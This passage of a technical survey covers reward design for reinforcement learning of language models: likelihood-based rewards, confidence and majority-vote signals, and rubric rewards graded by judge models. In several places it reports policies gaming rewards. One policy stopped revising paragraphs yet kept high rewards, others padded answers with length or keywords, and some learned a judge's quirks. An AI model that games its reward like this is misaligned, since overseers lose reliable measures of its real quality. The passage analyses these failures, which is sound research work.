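*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) is an early example and uses the log-probability of the reference as the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced VeriFree, which uses the product of the reference's token probabilities. If only one string counts as correct, this product equals the average reward from an exact-match check. Suppose the policy would write the reference 30% of the time after some piece of reasoning. An exact-match check returns 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time, so its reward is less noisy.

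For each question, training works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight pieces of reasoning, each ending just before the answer.
2. For each piece $i$, the program inserts the reference and computes its probability, $R_i$.
3. The advantage of each piece is $R_i$ minus the average of the other seven.
4. The update changes the probability of the reasoning according to its advantage, and raises the probability of the reference answer in proportion to $R_i$.

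The weighting in the last step matters when the reasoning is wrong. If the reasoning leads to the answer that seven apples remain but the reference is "6", training the model to write "6" anyway would teach it to ignore its reasoning. The probability of "6" is low after that reasoning, so VeriFree gives this update little weight.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to decide whether an answer matches the reference. The table gives accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

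| Model | MMLU-Pro: untrained | Verifier | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: untrained | Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched training with a verifier, without keeping a second model in memory. The verifier runs also penalised formatting errors and answers whose length differed from the reference answer's, so the two sets of runs differed in more than the scorer.

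VeriFree gives full credit to only one form of the answer. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads the policy to write "1.6" receives little reward. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this limits performance by adding equivalent correct answers to a mathematics training set, which improved results only slightly.

### RLPR and the score without reasoning

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with the mean, which let them keep questions with longer answers. They also computed $r'$, the mean probability of the reference when the policy does no reasoning, and subtracted it from the mean probability with reasoning, $r$:

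$$\hat r = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; r - r')\big)$$

Subtracting $r'$ is meant to reward only what the reasoning adds, since some references are easy to guess. But $r'$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, so subtracting $r'$ alone does not change the advantages. *NOVER* (2025), which describes another method of this kind, leaves out such a baseline for that reason. RLPR's lower limit of zero, like the threshold for embedding similarity in the Tibetan experiments, does affect the advantages. It gives the same advantage to all responses in a group whose reasoning made the reference less probable.

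RLPR also skips prompts whose rewards vary little within the group, which protects against GRPO amplifying tiny differences. The cut-off follows a moving average of the rewards' standard deviations during training.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, using eight responses per question. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

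| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 |
| Trained 1.5B verifier | 52.0 |
| Rule-based check | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 |

RLPR beat the rule-based check by a small margin with Qwen and by 3.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B. VeriFree did worse here than in Zhou and colleagues' own experiments. Yu and colleagues had to reproduce VeriFree on an older base model, and in a separate test they found it sensitive to the wording of the prompt template.

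Using the product instead of the mean reduced accuracy the most, from 55.4 to 33.5 on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5 to 34.2 on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. The untrained model scored higher, at 41.4 and 37.6. Removing the subtraction and its limits lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 2.4 points. The subtraction itself cancels, so that loss must come from the limit at zero, its effect on which prompts RLPR skips, or chance.

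The mean probability also distinguishes correct from incorrect finished answers well. Human annotators marked responses to 50 general questions as correct or incorrect, and Yu and colleagues measured how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. The rule-based check reached 0.61 and the trained verifier 0.69, and the mean probability did at least 20% better than the verifier.

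RLPR's reward depends on the reasoning and the reference but not on the answer the policy wrote, even though the update reinforces that answer too. Good reasoning followed by a wrong final answer therefore earns as much as good reasoning followed by the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) fixes this by measuring how probable the reference is given the policy's own answer. For example, a reference of "180 minutes" should be much more probable after "3 hours" than after "5 hours".

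A likelihood score can also add detail to a verifier's verdict, because a verdict of right or wrong gives a nearly correct answer the same score as a wild guess. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the reference for this. The benefit is uncertain. When Yu and colleagues added their reward to a rule-based check on mathematics data, the score on TheoremQA rose from 44.8 to 48.8, but the score on Minerva fell from 50.0 to 49.0.

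### Long free-form answers

Any particular long answer is very improbable word for word, however good it is. If each token of a 200-token reference has a probability of one third, the product is about $10^{-95}$. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, therefore use logarithms. Their method, JEPO, scores a whole group of $n$ pieces of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_n$ by the logarithm of the average probability of the reference $a^*$, given the question $x$:

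$$\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a^* \mid x, z_i)$$

If two pieces of reasoning give the reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, this score is −1.38, while the average of the two logarithms is −3.80. One good piece of reasoning is therefore enough for a fairly high score. JEPO credits each piece with the difference it makes to the group's score, and also trains the model directly on the reference. Tang and colleagues report that models trained with JEPO assigned a higher likelihood to long mathematical proofs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

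*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on about 50,000 proofs and 50,000 general instructions. It measured the perplexity of held-out references (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token), where lower is better. The results here are for Llama-3.2-3B, and the lengths include a few formatting tokens.

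| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning length | Instructions: perplexity | Instructions: reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Product | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Sum of logs | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about proofs when the product was the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so the tiny rewards led to tiny updates. GRPO does divide by it, so its updates would have been larger, but a few improbable words would probably have determined their direction.

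The other rewards matched fine-tuning, but the model stopped reasoning. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability of the reference, so reinforcement learning shortened the reasoning until almost none was left. From then on, training amounted to fine-tuning on the references. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. On mathematics problems with short answers, the reasoning shrank at first under the log reward and then recovered.

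Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, which may be why JEPO beat fine-tuning in their experiments. Both groups measured proof quality by the likelihood the model assigned to the reference proof, which is close to the training objective, so we don't know whether the models wrote better proofs.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, attribute the weak signal to dilution. They found that only about 2 to 3% of the tokens in a long reference typically depend on the reasoning. If good reasoning raises the probability of 3 tokens out of 100 by 0.4, the mean probability across all 100 rises by only 0.012. If the probabilities of the other 97 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, they give the mean a standard deviation of about 0.010, so the noise is nearly as large as the signal.

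Their reward gives more weight to tokens whose probability differs between the responses in a group:

$$r_i = \sum_{j} w_j \cdot \text{clip}(p_{ij}), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of reference token $j$ after reasoning $i$, and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation across the group. Clipping keeps tokens that are always very likely or very unlikely from adding noise. With $\omega$ between 1 and 2, as in their experiments, a token with a standard deviation of 0.3 gets at most 1.8 times the weight of one whose probability never changes. This correction is mild, so the clipping may matter as much as the weighting. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related method. According to Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, it weights tokens by their probability under a frozen model instead.

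The reward was tested on revising scientific paragraphs in response to reviewers and on answering medical questions. The figures are win rates against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Average log-probability | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| Mean probability | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Weighted probability | 57.8% | 54.2% |
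| Weighted probability with gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| Weighted probability with gate and prompt filter | 63.7% | 57.6% |

The gate discards a group of responses when too few of them meet basic yes-or-no requirements for the task. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues added it because the policy sometimes stopped revising the paragraphs and still earned high rewards. This can happen because the reward doesn't depend on the revision the policy writes. The prompt filter mainly keeps the prompts on which the probabilities vary most.

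*NOVER* reports larger gains on free-form tasks. Its main reward ranks the responses in a group by the perplexity of the reference, and for open-ended tasks it spaces the rewards evenly from the best response to the worst. Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.2% on story writing before training, 37.9% after fine-tuning and 50.8% with this method, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 67.7%. The formula divides the log-probability by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning, so longer reasoning ranks higher when the probability of the reference is the same. This may help keep the reasoning from disappearing. A separate reward works against this effect by favoring reasoning that is both shorter and better.

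Even with a usable signal, the policy still learns to favour the wording of whoever wrote the reference answer. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the RLPR reward when the policy's own answer is somewhat less probable than the reference. The rationale is that two answers probably agree if the same reasoning makes both probable. The method doesn't check whether they agree, so a wrong answer with a similar probability earns the same bonus. DARL beat RLPR by 3.35 points on a writing benchmark graded by a critic model. Its average gain on six reasoning benchmarks was 1.3 points, but almost all of that came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

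Likelihood rewards are therefore best suited to questions with one right answer that a program may fail to recognise, particularly if the answer is short. They can also help when many answers are acceptable and someone has written a good one, but there is less evidence for this, and the policy's own answers need a separate check.

### Confidence and agreement without a reference

Some rewards use the model's probabilities or samples without any reference. A confidence reward is higher when the model's predictions are less spread out, usually measured by entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. If a model assigns probability 0.6 to the answer "12" and 0.4 to "15", the entropy is 0.67. Changing these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05 lowers the entropy to 0.20 and raises the reward, whichever answer is right. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work found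 lower entropy helpful for reasoning only in certain model families.

A model can grow more confident in its mistakes even when training rewards correctness. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, a reward for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-3B's success on a set of mathematics problems from 14% to 38%. But the perplexity of the correct answers also rose, from 13 to 35. The model had probably become more certain of its wrong answers on the problems it still failed. A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't discourage this, because it gives confident and hesitant mistakes the same score. The log-probability reward gave about the same success rate with a perplexity of 1.8.

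A majority-vote reward treats the most common answer in a group as correct (*CPMobius*, 2026). In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a Qwen2.5-7B model was trained this way on the questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test, without their answers. Its accuracy on that test rose from 63.0% to 82.1%. Before this training, the model was already right most of the time, so the majority answer was usually right too.

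On harder questions, voting can lower accuracy instead. Suppose five of eight samples answer "12" and three give the correct answer, "15". Under GRPO, each "12" has an advantage of +0.77 and each "15" an advantage of −1.29. If training continues until all eight samples say "12", the average reward rises from 0.625 to 1 while accuracy falls from 37.5% to zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues summarise earlier theoretical work that found self-rewarding can only sharpen what a model already knows.

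Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, measured agreement in the reasoning rather than the final answer. They used word overlap and embedding similarity to compare each piece of reasoning with the others in its group. For each of 126 problems, they then compared the most and least typical reasoning behind correct answers. Human annotators found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 35% of the least typical cases and 22% of the most typical. Agreement is therefore some evidence of sound reasoning, but does not guarantee it.

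Son and colleagues trained models with the usual reward for correctness plus a bonus for agreement, which they gave only to responses with a verified correct answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.5% without the bonus. When every response could receive the bonus, right or wrong, the average was 51.9%. These figures come from single runs. Over three runs, the averages were 53.4% with the restricted bonus and 51.6% without it, with standard deviations of about 2 points, so the benefit could be due to chance. Son and colleagues did not test agreement as the only reward.

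These signals don't solve the problem of rewarding tasks with no reference answer, such as writing a poem. A majority vote needs answers that a program can match and count, and eight poems will all be different. A confidence reward can score a poem, but it would favour the most predictable one.

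## What a rubric reward is and how it is calculated

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each. A developer can write one without a reference answer. For the poem that has to end in "was tentacles all along", two criteria are that it is short and that it ends with those words. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns these verdicts into a reward. The poem's quality is still a matter of taste, but anyone can check its length and its last words, so the reward doesn't depend on taste alone.

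### What counts as a rubric

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of rubrics. The criteria are explicit and in ordinary language, they have a stated structure, such as weights, each covers a separate point, and a grader can check each one independently and reproducibly.

A rubric for advice on a mildly sprained ankle might look like this:

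| Label | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Names a sign that calls for an X-ray, such as being unable to put weight on the foot | 1.0 |
| Important | Recommends putting ice on the ankle | 0.7 |
| Optional | Gives a typical recovery time | 0.3 |
| Pitfall avoided | Does not recommend heat on the first day | 0.9 |

An overall rating, such as 7 out of 10, doesn't show which of these points an answer missed, and neither does a trained reward model's score. The model's standards come from preference labels, so a developer can't read those standards or correct one by editing a line of text.

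A list of general principles is closer to a rubric. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers by written principles. Chen and colleagues count this method among the forerunners of rubrics. But the principles have to fit any request, so they can't mention specifics such as X-rays.

Some rubrics apply the same criteria to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tested one with four criteria: the answer is accurate, complete, concise and useful in practice. Nobody has to write new criteria for each prompt, but the judge needs more knowledge to apply these general ones. For example, a judge can check whether advice on a sprain names a sign that calls for an X-ray mostly by reading it, but needs medical knowledge to check whether the advice is free of errors.

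A criterion can be binary (met or not met) or graded. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each criterion that needs a judge as 0, 0.5 or 1. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses grades of 0, 1 and 2 to train a model that rewrites search queries. It applies the same four criteria to every query, including whether the rewrite keeps the names and numbers in the user's question.

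GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, and finer scores make such groups less common. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers per group, all eight fail in 43% of groups ($0.9^8$). Bansal and colleagues found that rewards varied within 44% of groups when they combined the rubric with a graded score for the search results, compared with 6.5% for a success-or-failure reward. Part of this increase came from the search score, and some of the added variation may be noise.

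### From verdicts to a reward

For each prompt, training with a rubric works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, normally without seeing the rubric.
2. The judge reads the prompt, one answer and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion.
3. A formula combines the verdicts into one reward.
4. GRPO converts the group's rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

The usual formula is a normalised weighted sum. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

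$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights in the ankle rubric add up to 2.9. An answer that omits only the ice scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. An answer that omits only the X-ray sign scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, although that criterion is marked essential in the rubric. The rewards for a group of four answers might be as follows.

| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets every criterion | 2.9 | 1.00 | +1.32 |
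| B: misses the ice | 2.2 | 0.76 | +0.29 |
| C: misses the X-ray sign | 1.9 | 0.66 | −0.15 |
| D: misses the X-ray sign and recommends heat | 1.0 | 0.34 | −1.47 |

Training barely discourages answer C. If another answer like D replaced A, C's advantage would be +0.70, and training would make the omission more likely.

"Essential" is therefore only a label for a large weight. An answer that names the X-ray sign and avoids heat, but leaves out the ice and the recovery time, earns 0.66, the same score as answer C. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, meaning that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A developer who wants a criterion to be compulsory has to add a veto or a gate, which is a different kind of formula.

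The rubric makes the reward easier for a developer to interpret, but the policy never receives the separate verdicts. All tokens of an answer share one advantage, so training discourages the wrong sentence in answer D, which recommends heat, as much as the sentence recommending ice.

Dividing by the total weight puts the rewards for all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1. This matters only if the developer adds other rewards or drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

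### Negative weights

The ankle rubric gives credit for avoiding a mistake. Many rubrics instead describe the mistake and give it a negative weight. The denominator then contains only the positive weights, so that a perfect answer still scores 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

If recommending heat has a weight of −0.9, the four answers earn 1.00, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.05. The last three rewards are lower than before, but the advantages are the same. Rewording the pitfall subtracts 0.9 from every answer's points and changes the denominator from 2.9 to 2.0, and both changes cancel out when GRPO normalizes the rewards.

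The two versions stop being equivalent if the developer clips the reward so that it can't fall below zero, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does. An answer that meets no positive criterion and recommends heat would score −0.45, which clipping raises to 0. An answer that meets no positive criterion and doesn't mention heat also scores 0. Clipping therefore removes the penalty for harmful advice when the rest of the answer earns no points, which may happen often early in training.

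### HealthBench and PRBench

HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that several of these experiments use, is a collection of rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring, which uses the formula with negative weights. A single conversation can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

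A language model does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI found its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. The comparison used finished answers and did not include any from a policy trained on the grader's scores.

Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench. Each additional sentence may meet another criterion, and it costs nothing unless a negative criterion covers it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) therefore uses a correction for length:

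$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - k(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, $k$ is $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$, so every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers the score by 7.8 percentage points. After the correction, the medical model KMed-31B scores 25.3% with answers averaging about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2% with answers averaging about 1,700. Without the correction, KMed-31B would score about 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39%, so the correction reverses their order.

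*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to law and finance, with 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. One negative criterion penalises discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The professionals who wrote the rubrics first chose each criterion's level of importance, then a number of points within that level's range. A "critically important" criterion, without which the answer fails to address the question adequately, is worth 8 to 10 points, and a "slightly important" one is worth 1 to 3. Under a weighted sum, an answer gains more from meeting four slightly important criteria worth 3 points each than from meeting one critically important criterion worth 10.

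### How much a weight counts

Even experts don't always give the largest weights to the most necessary criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible.

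Better weights may not help much, at least for evaluating finished answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only their weighting and grouping. Neither change consistently improved the evaluation.

In training, a criterion's influence also depends on how much the answers differ on it. Suppose a criterion requires naming an X-ray sign, and the policy does so only 5% of the time. There is a 66% chance that none of the eight answers in a group names it. In that case the criterion affects all eight rewards equally, so GRPO cancels it whatever its weight. A minor criterion that the policy meets half the time, however, affects training in almost every group.

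Some judges return a continuous score for each criterion, often based on the probability of the word "yes". This can change the effective weights without the developer noticing. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a criterion's met and unmet scores can differ from one criterion to another. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much, even if their nominal weights are equal.

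Using several criteria can also average out the judge's mistakes. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if errors on different criteria are independent and have variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the error in the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. It equals the actual number when all weights are equal, and it is 3.5 for the four criteria of the ankle rubric. Bhattarai and colleagues note that errors the criteria share, such as a general preference for confident prose, don't average out.

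Averaging over criteria helps most when one answer is better than another on many of them. If two answers differ on only one of $M$ equally weighted criteria, their rewards differ by $1/M$, while the typical error in each reward is $\tau/\sqrt{M}$, where $\tau$ is the typical error on a single criterion. With ten criteria and $\tau = 0.3$, the rewards differ by 0.10 and the typical error in each is about 0.09. A long rubric can therefore make a single serious mistake harder to detect.

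### One score for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In the alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself for each answer, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. It could give the answer without the X-ray sign a 3 rather than the equivalent of 0.66, because the omission undermines the rest of the advice.

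However, a developer can't check how the judge arrived at the 3, and the judge might give a 5 to another answer with the same verdicts. A ten-point scale also produces many ties. The ankle rubric has four binary criteria, which allow 14 different rewards under explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation allows at most ten, and judges rarely use all of them.

Implicit aggregation differs from an ordinary overall rating because the judge is given a rubric describing what the answer should contain. But it doesn't produce a separate verdict for each criterion, so it loses much of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive.

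### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested both kinds of aggregation on two sets of questions, 20,166 in medicine and 20,625 in science. Half the medical questions were about diagnosis. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from its reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. In the medical rubrics, 31% of the criteria were essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls.

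The policy, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 answers per prompt and trained for 300 GRPO steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on three other rewards: a direct rating from 1 to 10, a rating with the reference answer provided, and the weighted sum of the four generic criteria.

The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 reports gains over direct ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, as Gunjal and colleagues state in its abstract. These gains are relative to the baseline score, so they correspond to fewer percentage points. An earlier version of the paper gives gains of 28% and 13%, based on these scores:

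| Training | HealthBench, 1,000 conversations | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Direct rating | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Rating with reference | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Generic rubric, explicit | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9% | 36.6% |

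The best rubric reward beat direct ratings by seven points on HealthBench, but ratings with a reference by only 0.3 points. Since the rubrics were based on the references, most of the gain may come from the information in the references rather than from the list format. On GPQA-Diamond, some models' scores varied by about four points across four runs, so the differences there are uncertain.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its quirks would keep that advantage in the test. The baselines trained with the same judge, which makes the comparison fairer, but the rubric-trained models had also trained on the kind of grading that HealthBench uses. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its questions have fixed correct answers.

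Explicit aggregation did worse than implicit aggregation with both sets of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the judge balances the criteria better than fixed weights do. The wording of the pitfalls might be another reason. The paper describes pitfalls as positive statements, such as avoiding misinformation, which earn credit when the answer meets them. But its instructions for writing rubrics require pitfalls that describe faults, beginning with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and give them negative weights. If any of these were given positive weights without being reworded, explicit aggregation would have rewarded the fault. In implicit aggregation, a judge reading the whole rubric could still have treated it as a fault.

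A second set of experiments used HealthBench's own conversations for training and kept others for testing. All the rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

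The weakest rubric reward scored 32.0% and the rating with a reference scored 31.7%, which is hardly a difference, although Gunjal and colleagues write that it significantly surpassed the rating. The 35.9% run appears to have the same training set-up as a run in another experiment that scored 37.2%, so a gap of one point could easily be chance. The gap between the model-written and the physicians' rubrics could easily be chance too.

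The comparison between 35.9% and 31.7% is more informative because both rewards used the same reference answers. Turning those references into rubrics seems to have added about four points. There was no such gain on the 20,000 medical questions. Many of those probably have one correct diagnosis, which a judge can look up in the reference, whereas a HealthBench conversation may require several different things. The rubric written without a reference is also useful because it matched the rating with a reference without needing an expert answer for each prompt.

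Another experiment varied the design of the rubric:

| Rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| Four generic criteria | 29.0% |
| Essential criteria only | 35.6% |
| All criteria, no weights | 37.6% |
| No pitfalls | 38.4% |
| All criteria, with weights | 37.2% |

The generic rubric was eight points behind the full one, far more than the variation between runs. In the first set of experiments, the generic rubric did no better than a direct rating. Criteria written for the prompt give the judge information about the subject that general advice about accuracy and completeness does not. Removing the weights or the pitfalls had little effect, though the judge could still infer what mattered from the text of the criteria.

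Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics help weaker judges. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with direct ratings. The scores were 25.0% and 24.9% with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and 27.9% and 25.3% with GPT-4o-mini. Rubrics did not lower the score with any of the three judges, but their benefit did not shrink steadily as the judge got larger.

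In a test that involved no training, judge models compared expert answers with versions that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size identify the better answer, and helped small judges most. This test probably favours rubrics based on references, because the better answer in each pair was the expert's.

### A verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion

If a rubric has only one criterion, with weight 1, the weighted sum equals the verdict on that criterion. When that verdict comes from matching a known answer or running tests, the sum is the verifiable reward used for mathematics and code. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards are a special case of rubric rewards.

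The same formula correctly describes rewards from a fixed rule and rewards from a judge, but it leaves out how the verdict is reached. Unlike a fixed rule, a judge can change its verdict on a second reading or give credit for a claim that merely sounds right. Gunjal and colleagues expect explicit criteria to be harder to exploit than an opaque score, but they did not test this.

The formula also makes it easy to miss that a check can count for less when it becomes one criterion among many. An answer with a wrong dose earns zero under a verifiable reward that checks the dose, but it can earn 0.9 under a rubric that gives the dose a tenth of the total weight.

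### Training with the source document hidden

A judge should give more reliable verdicts if it has something to check the answer against. Bhattarai and colleagues gave the judge the source document for each question but hid it from the policy. Gunjal and colleagues also hid their references from the policy, but their judge received the reference information mostly through the rubric.

The documents came from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical texts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, turned them into about 100,000 questions, each with a passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Each criterion lists the required elements, the expected keywords and a way of checking them. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question and generated 32 answers to each one. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B then read each answer together with the passage and the rubric,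 and awarded full or partial credit for each criterion. Using a smaller model as the judge saves computation, because the judge runs on every answer while the larger model writes each rubric only once.

On questions held back from training, the rubric reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning on answers derived from the same documents reached 41.8%. Bhattarai and colleagues also tested the trained model on four benchmarks that don't use a rubric.

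| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The policy never saw the passages, so it couldn't have copied them, and the benchmark questions don't come from the documents. The GPQA results therefore suggest that training on scientific rubrics improved more than the policy's ability to satisfy those rubrics. But the original model scored no better than guessing among four options, so part of the gain could come from giving answers in the expected form. This comparison also doesn't include the fine-tuned model, so we can't separate the effect of the reward from that of extra practice on scientific questions.

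The rise to 71.7% is harder to interpret because GPT-OSS-20B provided both the training rewards and the test scores, and it checked for expected keywords as part of its scoring. A policy could raise its score by using more technical terms, even if its explanations did not improve. The results come from a single training run, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare the judge's scores with those of human experts or another judge.

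## Where rubric criteria come from and how they are revised

A rubric reward measures only what its criteria cover, so much depends on who wrote them and what information the writer had. Many developers now have a language model write the criteria. Model-written rubrics often miss what people consider essential, and even a good criterion stops affecting training once every answer meets it. Several methods therefore revise the rubric during training.

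### One question, four rubrics

One prompt in a test set for rubrics reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate and leaves unclear whether the 120,000 is a single deposit or a yearly amount. A single deposit would grow to about 291,000 at 3% and to about 519,000 at 5%. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints the rubric that people wrote for this prompt and one that a model wrote from the prompt alone. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

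| Source of the criteria | Typical criterion | What the rubric can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Says that the rate is missing, asks for it and doesn't guess | Faults that nobody expected |
| The instruction alone | Calculates the savings correctly | Needs that the user left unstated |
| A reference answer that assumes 3% | Arrives at about 291,000 | Good answers that differ from the reference |
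| A better answer that asks for the rate and a worse one that assumes 3% | Asks for the missing rate | Faults that both answers share |

Experts know what a user in this position needs, but their time is expensive. Having a model extract criteria from the instruction costs almost nothing, but it adds no information beyond the model's general knowledge. In this case, an answer that made up a 3% rate passed the model-written rubric, while one that asked for the rate failed.

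A reference answer adds facts, which is probably why rubrics written with one did about four points better in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiments. However, any mistake in the reference also becomes a criterion. Comparing two answers shows what goes wrong in practice, but somebody has to know which answer is better. If the better one is also longer, the model may write a criterion that rewards length.

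### Checklists built from failed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of having a model write yes-or-no criteria. In the direct method, the model reads only the instruction. In the candidate-based method, it also reads answers from four models of different sizes, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each criterion a weight from 0 to 100.

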